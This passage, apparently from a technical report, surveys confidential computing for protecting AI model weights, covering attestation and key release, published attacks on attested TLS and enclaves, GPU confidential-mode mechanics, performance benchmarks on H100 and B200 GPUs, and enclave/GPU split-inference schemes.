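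A remote service may check the GPU, or the virtual machine may do so itself. In Meta's system, the virtual machine checks the GPU while booting and shuts down if the check fails. Other parties can rely on the result because the processor's measurement includes the checking code. Meta also accepts only the GPU firmware versions it has deployed, which are fewer than NVIDIA has signed.

If the evidence passes, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but can't read it. Inside the virtual machine, a loading program decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU.

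Each signature in this sequence proves something fairly narrow.

| Signed item | Signer | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the processor's key | Intel or AMD | The key belongs to a genuine processor | Who has the machine, and whether anyone has stolen the key |
| Processor's report | The processor's signing component | Which software the virtual machine started with | Whether that software is safe, and what has happened since |
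| GPU's report | The GPU | A genuine GPU runs this firmware with these settings | Whether the GPU belongs to this virtual machine |
| GPU reference values | NVIDIA | Which measurements match firmware that NVIDIA released | Whether the firmware has flaws |

The TEE.fail researchers showed that the gaps matter in practice by using false reports and borrowed GPU evidence. The security of the signatures also depends on their underlying algorithms, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a mathematical breakthrough against those algorithms as a risk. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithms and so gives no basis for judging whether attestation signatures are at risk.

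### Protecting the model and protecting the user

The key exchange above follows the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025. The design involves a model owner, a user and a service provider who do not trust one another. It aims to hide the weights from everyone outside the enclave, and to hide the user's prompts and the model's answers even from the model's owner. A system can meet either aim without the other. For example, if the provider decrypts prompts before forwarding them to the enclave, the provider can read them even though the weights stay protected.

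To protect prompts as well, the user's software checks the enclave's evidence and encrypts each prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The user must then trust the program in the enclave, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to be open to inspection. They recommend a generic loader that contains no secrets and can run many models. This loader should rarely need to change, so there would be fewer new versions to audit.

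The design also leaves the owner to decide where to put the key service, and each option has a cost.

- The cloud provider's own key service is convenient and may already support attestation. But the provider has access to it, as does anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account.
- A key service on the owner's machine removes the provider's access. The owner must then build it securely, connect it over an outside network and check attestation evidence correctly.
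- A key service inside the enclave never exposes the key to the outside. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may survive only as long as one enclave stays running.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This works because a server needs the key only at startup, and keeping the service offline the rest of the time gives a thief few chances to request the key.

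Anthropic has not said that it runs Claude this way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* calls the work early research and says it is too soon to predict specific designs. The version it describes gives weaker protection than the reference design. A small trusted loader runs in its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the system. Anthropic says the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, so for now it relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This protects the weights from faults in Anthropic's serving software, but a dishonest provider could still reach them.

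### Models on customers' machines

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running a developer's secret model on hardware that the customer controls. Today the customer usually has to choose between sending its data to the developer's service and running a model whose weights are public. In NVIDIA's architecture, the developer delivers the model encrypted, and a key-release service checks the attestation evidence before the customer's machine can decrypt it. The developer keeps control of the weights and never sees the prompts, while the customer decides what data goes in, where answers go and what the system may log.

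The documented version uses two products from the security company Fortanix, one to handle attestation and policy and another to store and release keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes this as one validated implementation and says other key managers could fill the same role. In October 2025, Fortanix announced a commercial product based on the same approach (Fortanix, 2025).

NVIDIA's architecture should stop a curious administrator from copying the weights. But the customer also has physical possession of the server. If the customer is willing to attempt an attack like TEE.fail, the developer may have to depend on contracts and on the customer's fear of being caught.

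### What is already in use

Companies already run attested AI services, but the best-documented ones protect users' data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil that are in production. Meta owns both the model and the machines used for WhatsApp's service, so it doesn't need to hide the weights from an outside host. The AI developer Cohere describes a similar service in its *Security Model*. That service aims to keep prompts and answers from both the cloud provider and Cohere itself.

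There is less public evidence about deployments that protect weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for voice models. These short notices on a vendor's marketing page suggest that the approach is in use outside the laboratory, but they include no results from attempts to steal a model.

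### RAND's conditions

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities, and the attackers they must withstand range from state-sponsored groups to the most capable states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when available, and attaches three conditions:

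- The enclave includes protections against physical attack.
- A key that the enclave generates and stores inside itself encrypts the weights.
- The code in the enclave is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it uses the weights only as the model's work requires.

Intel's and AMD's current confidential virtual machines do not appear to meet the condition on physical attacks, since both companies treat those attacks as out of scope. The ordinary key service in the walkthrough fails the condition on keys because the key exists outside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this condition effectively requires a key service inside the enclave, which current products make difficult. A developer could meet the condition on code today with enough effort.

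RAND's recommendation is therefore better read as a target for future hardware than as approval of current products. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts to look for undiscovered flaws in every component that protects the weights. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the 2025 design is partly his elaboration of RAND's advice.

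### A shell inside the enclave

Attestation records what a virtual machine started with, but an administrator may still have a legitimate way to enter it later. Many cloud operators manage their machines with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a cluster. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a shell inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. This doesn't change the measurement, and memory encryption doesn't help because the administrator is now inside the enclave. If the weights or their key are readable there, the administrator can copy them.

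EnclaveX, a system by Schambach and colleagues, attests the application as well as the machine. An attestation service checks the virtual machine and the GPU, then gives a signing key to a module in the virtual machine's kernel. When the model-serving program starts, the module hashes it and signs the result. The service compares this hash with the owner's policy and sends the decryption key only to that program, not to others such as a shell. EnclaveX also turns off the kernel features that would let an administrator dump the program's memory.

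The extra step took about 0.015 seconds, on top of 1.16 seconds for attesting the machine and GPU. However, the researchers skipped verifying Intel's signature because the test processor was a pre-production model. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise.

A bigger concern is that only the kernel separates the application from the administrator. EnclaveX does not encrypt the program's memory a second time, so both share one hardware enclave. An administrator who found a flaw in the kernel could presumably read the key. The evaluation measured speed and did not test the system against an attack by an administrator.

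Another remedy is to remove the interfaces an attacker could use. Meta has removed network interfaces and all non-essential services from its virtual machines, and data passes through a few controlled channels. Other systems keep the management commands but use a policy to limit which ones the host may run, which works only if the policy is correct. Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems, generated policies with a faulty check on copying files into the virtual machine. According to the GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026), a malicious program on the host could use the flaw to overwrite critical files and effectively take over the whole virtual machine.

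### Evidence from the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail on the network. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the server normally proves its name with a certificate. Many confidential services use attested TLS, which adds the enclave's evidence to the handshake. In two such protocols, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard, the evidence replaces the usual certificate, so the client learns that a genuine enclave is running the right software but not whose enclave it is.

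Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, call the resulting attack "diversion". Someone who controls the network can redirect a client to any server that runs the same software in an enclave. If the attacker has broken one such enclave, every client that relies on the protocol is exposed. Breaking an enclave doesn't necessarily require physical access. Sardar (2025) gives the example of Foreshadow, an earlier attack that exploited how processors run instructions ahead of time.

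In a related attack, called relay, an attacker presents genuine evidence from one machine as if it came from another. In the simplest version, the client sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to a genuine enclave, and the attacker presents the enclave's reply as its own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and found that none reliably prevented relay. The seven methods used nonces, the server's public key, an early value derived from the handshake, and combinations of these.

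Including the public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs the enclave's private key for that connection. But if this key leaks, the client has no further protection. A stronger design would make the evidence depend on the secret key that encrypts the actual data. That key doesn't exist until the handshake is nearly over, after the enclave has sent its evidence, so Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake.

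The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing, Contrast, Cocos AI and a demonstration from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It is easy to miss, and Meta's system had it even after Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the design. According to a third-party summary, *What we learned about TEE security*, the auditors found that an attacker could reuse old evidence. Meta responded by tying the evidence to the client's TLS nonce, which is one of the seven methods that Sardar and colleagues later broke.

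In their replies, the companies differ mainly on how serious the attack is. Miladinovic and colleagues, writing for Cocos AI, accept the finding and plan a stronger link between the evidence and the handshake. They also stress that an attacker must first extract a private key from the enclave, which is true of their system but not of one that uses only a nonce. The consortium archived its demonstration in July 2026, and the draft standard's authors withdrew it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Privasys, another affected vendor, switched in September to attestation after the handshake, and lists Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable at that time.

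In Meta's October 2026 description, the attestation evidence is still part of the handshake and tied to a nonce and a public key, so the objection probably still applies. But Meta now records its authorised processors in a public log. If phones accept only processors listed in that log, an attacker can no longer divert them to a compromised machine outside Meta's fleet.

The release of model keys is less exposed to relay attacks than an ordinary attested connection. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the key service encrypts the data key with the public key in the evidence, so an attacker who relays a genuine enclave's evidence gets back a message that only that enclave can decrypt. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends a similar order for all connections, in which the enclave passes attestation, receives a secret, and then uses the secret to set up the connection.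 Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells such a system, argues that an impostor could never get the secret because it could not pass attestation. This holds only while attestation keys stay safe, because an attacker with a stolen one can sign a false report containing the attacker's own public key, and the key service will then encrypt the data key for the attacker.

The key service needs a way to identify which processors to accept. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider, and Intel's scheme has a machine's owner sign the machine's identity number. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a version that works across Intel, AMD and Arm. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique number, and the verifier compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from a processor doesn't help an outsider,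 because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that processor. In a prototype, the check added about 5 milliseconds.

This check, like others on a machine's location, helps a developer only if they trust the organisation that runs the machine. Under NVIDIA's architecture, that organisation would be the customer.

### Approved code that leaks the weights

Even a perfect attestation system will release the key to a bad program if the owner has approved that program. Gloria Z notes that software that sends its data to another server destroys confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption. The measurement identifies the program but does not show what it does, so someone has to read the code.

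They also have to check that the running program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. One party publishes the program, and the others build their own copies to compare with it. Every step has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the final enclave image. Without a reproducible build, whoever builds the program or an intruder on the build machine could add a way to copy the weights.

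A program can also misbehave because of something left out of its measurement. According to the same third-party summary, the Trail of Bits audit of Meta's system found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the virtual machine loaded a configuration file after the measurement, and an attacker could inject code through that file. In another, the measurement left out hardware tables supplied by the hypervisor, so the hypervisor could use them to add a fake device and read memory. In both cases the virtual machine would have presented a valid measurement while under attack. Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the source code of the same system and found no way to make it use data for unapproved purposes.

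An attacker can also restart an old version of an approved program that has a known flaw and request the key. The request will succeed until the owner removes that version's measurement from the key service's policy. Meta publishes a revocation list of withdrawn software every three hours. Each list is valid for 24 hours, so an attacker who held back newer lists might be able to keep using a withdrawn version for up to a day.

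Anthropic tries to keep the amount of trusted code small. Most of its serving software would run outside the trusted part and never handle unencrypted weights. The loader would run only programs signed by a secure build server after several engineers had reviewed them. Anthropic is also considering a limit on how fast data can leave a server that holds unencrypted weights. At 1 MB per second, copying out a 140 GB model would take about 39 hours, which would give the owner time to notice. The cap would have to be enforced outside the program it limits, since code that leaks weights could also bypass a limit built into it.

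## Extending the enclave to GPUs, and what it costs

A confidential virtual machine blocks outside devices from reading its memory, and the processor treats a GPU as an outside device. Confidential mode lets the virtual machine and the GPU work together by encrypting the data that passes between them. The GPU still does its arithmetic at full speed on unencrypted numbers, so the slowdown depends mostly on how often the CPU and GPU communicate. In a model spread over several GPUs, it also depends on how much data the GPUs exchange.

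### How confidential mode works

Suppose a server is about to run a language model on an H100 in confidential mode. NVIDIA and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe these steps.

1. The host turns the mode on and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware erases its memory, sets up a hardware firewall against the host and only then enables the PCIe link.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if someone records every message. The virtual machine then attests the GPU.
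3. To send weights, the driver encrypts them and writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer (or bounce buffer), an area of host memory outside the enclave that the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks its authentication code and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. Results return the same way.
4. To start a calculation, the driver sends a command to run a kernel, which here means a small GPU program and not the core of an operating system. The driver encrypts and signs both commands and kernels before they cross the PCIe link.
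5. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU destroys the keys and erases its memory again.

The message count that prevents replays is also an input to the AES-GCM cipher, so the same data produces different ciphertext each time it is encrypted, unlike on the CPU's memory bus. The software should replace the keys periodically, but NVIDIA (2025) lists this as unsupported on Blackwell in its August 2025 release.

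Gu and colleagues tested some of these protections on an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the GPU's control-register space returned only zeros to the host, but 1,042 fields still returned other values, and no public documentation explains what most of them do. They also found that the channel the driver uses to manage the GPU encrypts commands but leaves most of the queue's bookkeeping readable, so a hostile host can follow the driver's activity and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They could not fully check the path that carries a model's calculations, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source.

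Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed because it has dedicated hardware for it, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The feature arrived after the chips. NVIDIA's August 2025 release still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, and a user in the thread later confirmed that driver version 590 let eight B200s work together.

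Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can start the GPU in a special mode that the attestation report identifies, so a key service can withhold weights from a GPU in that mode. The restrictions can slow programs down indirectly. Some serving software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, but the usual GPU timer is unreliable in confidential mode, so the software may keep a slower version.

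### Is GPU memory encrypted?

NVIDIA leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, which the company considers secure against everyday physical attack tools.

Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory traffic seems to depend on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips outside the processor package, and NVIDIA states that this GPU encrypts its traffic with them. NVIDIA makes no such statement about the B200 when describing its confidential mode in the same document. This difference may be why accounts of Blackwell disagree.

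NVIDIA's white paper on both generations is also unclear about whether GPU memory is encrypted. In it, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but the sentence covers Hopper too, whose memory NVIDIA says is unencrypted. They probably mean that data is encrypted on its way in and out. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but its list of what the system encrypts includes only the links and the command channel.

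Nothing in these NVIDIA documents shows that the B200 encrypts its memory, so the cautious assumption for both the B200 and the H100 is still that weights in GPU memory are unencrypted.

### Measurements on Blackwell

Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, who wrote that benchmark study in June 2026, work for Confidential.ai, a company that may have an interest in showing that the overhead is low. They used a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. For each comparison, they ran the same workload on the same disks and GPUs, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode. The results therefore combine the overhead of protecting the CPU with that of protecting the GPU.

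They restarted the system between runs because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a slow state. An early run without this precaution showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually lost 2%.

| Workload | Software | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Standard SGLang | 34–39% of throughput |
| Nemotron 120B, one GPU | Standard SGLang, with overlap off | 2–3% of throughput |
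| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU | Patched SGLang | Under 1% at most settings, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs | Patched SGLang | 1.5% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs | Patched SGLang | 2.8–3.6% of throughput |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | Megatron | About 10–13% more time |

Asad and Grunseid put the overhead for inference at about 1–3% when well configured and 30–40% with stock software. Most of that difference comes from how SGLang, a program for serving language models, schedules its work. SGLang normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still sending the last token back to the CPU. Confidential mode makes the CPU wait for this transfer to finish, so the GPU sits idle between steps. For Qwen3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests, the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Nemotron avoids most of this loss because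 its design prevents SGLang from preparing the next step early even without confidential mode.

The main patch moves the waiting to a separate worker so that the scheduler can continue. The table overstates the patch's effect because the unpatched result comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and the patched one from a model with 72 billion. A fixed delay matters less in the larger model because each step takes longer. In a single-GPU test, which provides better evidence, the patches cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without protection. At the time of the study, the standard releases of the main serving programs did not include this change.

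### The cost of starting each kernel

Language models generate text one token at a time. Each pass, called a decode step, can involve hundreds of kernels. Asad and Grunseid found that launching one kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They wrote a test program that imitates a decode step with about 181 launches.

| How the CPU starts the step | Mode off | Mode on | Slowdown |
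|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2.644 ms | 6.358 ms | 2.41 times |
| One graph | 2.500 ms | 2.589 ms | 1.04 times |

A graph records the whole sequence of kernels so that the CPU can start it with one command. This cuts the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times because the CPU incurs the launch overhead once instead of 181 times.

Asad and Grunseid propose a simple formula: the added time per step is the number of launches multiplied by 12 microseconds. For this program it gives

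181 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms.

The measured difference is 6.358 − 2.644 ≈ 3.7 ms, so the formula accounts for less than 60% of the slowdown. The paper doesn't explain the other 1.5 ms.

With the graph, the program does the same arithmetic and still returns a token to the CPU, yet confidential mode adds only 0.09 ms. Nearly all the missing time must therefore come from launching the kernels separately.

Part of it may come from the CPU no longer being able to work ahead. In normal operation, 181 separate launches take the CPU about 0.6 ms but make the step only 0.14 ms longer than using a graph, so the CPU evidently does most of its launching while the GPU is busy. If confidential mode prevents this overlap completely, the 2.8 ms that the CPU spends on launches adds to the graph's 2.6 ms, for a total of 5.4 ms. That still leaves about 0.9 ms unexplained, or 5 microseconds per launch.

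Launches in a realistic step may also take longer than the isolated test suggests. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor and measured about 31 microseconds per launch when eight GPUs were in confidential mode together. If the CPU could still work ahead perfectly, 35 microseconds per launch would explain the whole 6.4 ms. The published measurements fit either explanation or a mixture of both.

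Their test with vLLM, another serving program, is inconclusive. Confidential mode added 2.28 ms to each step of a 9-billion-parameter model with eight simultaneous requests. They divide this by 12 microseconds per launch, get about 185 launches and say this confirms the formula. But they don't report how they counted vLLM's launches independently, so they seem to assume the time per launch that the test is meant to check. At 20 microseconds per launch, the same delay would mean about 114 launches.

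It's also unclear which part of the GPU causes the delay. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the encrypted channel to the GPU's management processor. Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the driver in the operating system's kernel, while CUDA programs use the copy engines and a separate security processor. Graphs should help in either case because they reduce the number of launches.

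The fixed delay also matters less on busy servers, because one graph launch can process many requests together and a larger batch spreads the delay over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid project that vLLM's penalty will fall from about 50% extra time per step with eight requests to about 15% at the batch sizes of a production server, but they have not measured this.

### Traffic between GPUs

A large model often uses tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices in each layer across several GPUs. The GPUs then have to combine their partial results over NVLink before the next stage of the calculation.

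In Asad and Grunseid's tests on four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11–18%. The operation that combines partial results slowed from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of about 16%, although the study lists it as 10%. Small writes to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

The GPUs exchange far more data while processing a prompt than while generating a single token, so the loss depends on the mix of the two. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, with 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The 1.1% comes from a single run. Two sessions of that test, each with five runs per mode, gave more reliable median losses of 3.6% and 2.8%.

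Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss, to 1.5%, and kept 94% of the throughput. But the operator may not be able to give the other four GPUs to another customer. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers, every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses several GPUs must have all the GPUs on the host. The operator could still run a second copy of the model inside the same virtual machine.

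Asad and Grunseid also recommend avoiding tensor parallelism for long prompts. When they split MiniMax's attention layers across two GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5-397B, which they ran without this split, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. The split plausibly explains the difference, but the two tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs, so they don't isolate its effect.

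Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. A dense 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, or 13% longer, and a model that uses only some of its roughly 43 billion parameters for each token took 11% longer. With 8-bit arithmetic, the dense model took 24% longer, a result the headline range leaves out. The lower precision shortens the calculations but not the communication between GPUs, so the communication, which encryption slows, takes up a larger share of each step.

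### Why other studies found larger losses

Other measured performance losses range from a few percent to more than half. The table gives throughput losses relative to an unprotected system, except for the H200 figures, which are shown as published.

| | GPU | Software | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Patched SGLang | 72 billion parameters and larger | About 1–3% when well configured |
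| NVIDIA | B300 | Patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | TensorRT-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% at batch size 1, 35.0% at 64 |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Not named | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B | 15.0% and 17.5% |

The B300 figures come from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026). NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and some of its results reach that level. The 7.5% loss occurred with 1,024-token prompts and 128 simultaneous requests. With the same number of requests but 8,192-token prompts, the loss was 3.5%. NVIDIA sells the hardware, but its figures agree fairly well with those from the B200 study.

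Schambach and colleagues, who built EnclaveX, reported the largest loss in throughput, 62.8% at batch size 1, but some of it may come from how they calculated the percentage. They found that the time between tokens rose by as much as 73.9% at small batch sizes. With one request at a time, that would reduce throughput by only about 43%. They describe their percentages as relative to the unprotected system, but the numbers fit better if 62.8% means that the unprotected system was 62.8% faster than the protected one. The losses would then be about 39% at batch size 1 and 26% at batch size 64.

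Even these lower figures are far above 1–3%, and the workload probably explains much of the difference. Schambach and colleagues used a small model at 8-bit precision, with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. Each step is short, so a fixed delay takes up a large share of it. In the B200 study, confidential mode added 2.8 ms per token to unpatched Qwen3-8B. The larger Nemotron model took 22 ms per step at that load, so the same delay would reduce its throughput by only about 11%.

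The software probably matters too. Schambach and colleagues used an early 2025 version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software, and don't mention any patches for confidential mode. Their result at batch size 64 is closer to the 34–39% loss for unpatched SGLang running a similar-sized model on a B200 than to any patched result.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. The three work for Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B, relative to the speed in confidential mode. The table gives the gaps relative to normal speed, which are 15.0% and 17.5%.

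They also found that the average wait for a first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%. These figures are a poor guide to an ordinary service, because the server was badly overloaded and most of the measured delay was time in the queue. Mistral-7B received ten requests per second but could complete only about 1.5, so requests waited about 280 seconds for their first token even without confidential mode.

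Their second experiment is more useful for planning. They kept a set number of requests running at once, then raised that number until throughput stopped rising. Without protection, Qwen3-30B reached about 1.01 requests per second with 40 simultaneous requests. In confidential mode, it levelled off at 0.84 with 32. An operator who measured the slowdown only at light load could therefore buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% extra capacity and then testing the real workload.

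It is unknown how much of the difference comes from the hardware, because none of these studies ran the same model and software on two generations of GPU. Wang and colleagues also did no low-level profiling that could show where the time went. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink can't explain its better results on a single GPU. The B200 study suggests that software can remove most of the penalty there, but nobody has repeated its patched tests on an H100 or H200.

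### Loading the weights

Before it can answer requests, the server has to move the weights through the encrypted link to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large transfers to a B200. A 140 GB model, which fits on one of these GPUs, would take

140 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 14 seconds.

Loading would take 2.7 seconds at the 51.6 GB per second they measured with confidential mode off. But elsewhere they give the confidential speed as 3.5 GB per second, which would make the loading time 40 seconds, and they don't explain the difference. NVIDIA reported roughly 4 GB per second when it launched confidential mode on the H100.

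The CPU limits transfer speed because it uses only about one core to encrypt the traffic for each GPU. Adding program threads doesn't help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed to 5.4 GB per second. Several GPUs can load in parallel, though, since each has its own encrypted session. If a 140 GB model were spread evenly over eight GPUs and every link ran at full speed, loading could take less than two seconds.

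Even a 40-second load hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for days. It matters more for a service that keeps switching models, or that stores some weights in host memory because they don't fit on the GPU. Such a service would repeatedly send weights over the slow link while users wait.

### Costs and risks the benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks measure the performance overhead of confidential mode, but not whether it keeps the weights secret. Asad and Grunseid exclude security from their study, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks signatures on startup software, turned off. A fast system could still have flaws like the exposed queue data that Gu and colleagues found, or be vulnerable to a physical attack on the CPU.

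Asad and Grunseid also did not measure startup or attestation. EnclaveX's attestation time of 1.16 seconds excludes network delays because the verifier ran on the same machine. None of the studies measured the total time from starting a confidential virtual machine to answering the first request. Operators who add servers when demand rises would need that figure.

Traffic between machines could cause a larger slowdown. Ordinary AI clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode, so data has to go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU, with slow encrypted copies at both ends. This affects models too large for one server. It also affects services that process prompts on some machines and generate answers on others, since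 they must move each request's intermediate data between the two. Asad and Grunseid describe the problem but do not measure it.

Newer hardware may remove part of this overhead. The TDISP standard lets a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card directly, so data no longer needs a staging buffer. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must support the matching link encryption. The B200 server in the 2026 tests did not yet have that support. NVIDIA also advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that places 72 GPUs in one protected domain. Traffic for a model that fits in such a rack could stay on encrypted NVLink instead of passing through the CPUs.

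## Splitting a model between an enclave and an untrusted GPU

Only recent server GPUs have a confidential mode. GPUs in phones, laptops and older servers can't protect a model, and the enclaves on these devices often have too little protected memory to run one alone. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) lists 16 to 64 MB for Arm's TrustZone and about 128 MB for SGX on ordinary PCs. A single weight matrix in one of Llama-3 8B's 32 layers takes 112 MB.

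Server enclaves have more memory, but the CPU still has to do the arithmetic. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (*No Privacy Left Outside*, 2023) ran three image classifiers entirely inside SGX on a desktop computer and processed 1.6 to 7.7 images per second. The same computer's GPU processed 103 to 495 images per second without protection.

Researchers have therefore tried to split the work. The GPU does the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the arithmetic, and the enclave does the rest and holds the secrets needed to use the GPU's results. The attacker is usually the device's owner, who controls the operating system and the GPU and sees everything that enters or leaves the enclave. The designers assume the enclave leaks nothing, which is optimistic given the bus and ciphertext attacks described earlier.

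The owner can still copy the model through its answers, so the usual goal is black-box security, which means the exposed part of the model should help a thief no more than the answers alone would.

### Keeping some layers inside

DarkneTZ (2020) puts a few sensitive layers in the enclave and leaves the others on the GPU in plaintext. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the enclave held only the last layer. Other schemes protect the first few layers or randomly chosen middle layers.

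An attacker can exactly copy the layers outside the enclave. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker can also record the inputs and outputs of the layers inside and train substitutes for them. In its design, a branch of the model outside the enclave sends its intermediate results to a branch inside, and only the final answer comes out. On a Raspberry Pi, this used up to 2.45 times less enclave memory than running the whole model inside, but was at most 1.22 times as fast.

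### Masking the activations

Slalom, by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, hides the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Suppose the enclave holds an activation *x* and needs *xW*, where *W* is a weight matrix. It adds a random mask *r* and sends *x* + *r* to the GPU, which returns

(*x* + *r*)*W* = *xW* + *rW*.

The enclave subtracts *rW* and is left with *xW*.

For example, if *x* = (2, 3) and *W* has the columns (1, 2) and (4, 5), the correct answer is (8, 23). All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100.

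1. The enclave picks *r* = (60, 99) and sends *x* + *r* = (62, 1).
2. The GPU multiplies by *W* and returns (64, 51).
3. The enclave subtracts *rW* = (56, 28) and gets (8, 23).

If the enclave picks each entry of *r* uniformly from 0 to 100 and never reuses *r*, the masked vector reveals nothing about *x*. But the GPU still needs *W* itself, so Slalom protects the user's data and not the model. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their theft experiments for this reason. Slalom also checks the GPU's results, using a method related to checksums on matrix arithmetic.

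Later schemes for protecting weights use the same mask. Computing *rW* takes as much work as computing *xW*, so the mask saves work only if the enclave has *rW* ready in advance. For the 112 MB matrix in Llama-3 8B, one pair of *r* and *rW* takes about 74 KB. Fresh pairs for that matrix in all 32 layers would take 2.4 MB per token, or 2.4 GB for a 1,000-token answer, and someone would have to compute every pair beforehand.

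### Disguising the weights

To protect the model as well, the enclave can give the GPU a disguised version of *W*. A cheap disguise multiplies each column by a secret number and then shuffles the columns:

*W*′ = *WD*Π,

where *D* is a diagonal matrix of secret multipliers and Π is a secret permutation. The enclave reverses both steps on the result, since *xW*′Π⁻¹*D*⁻¹ = *xW*.

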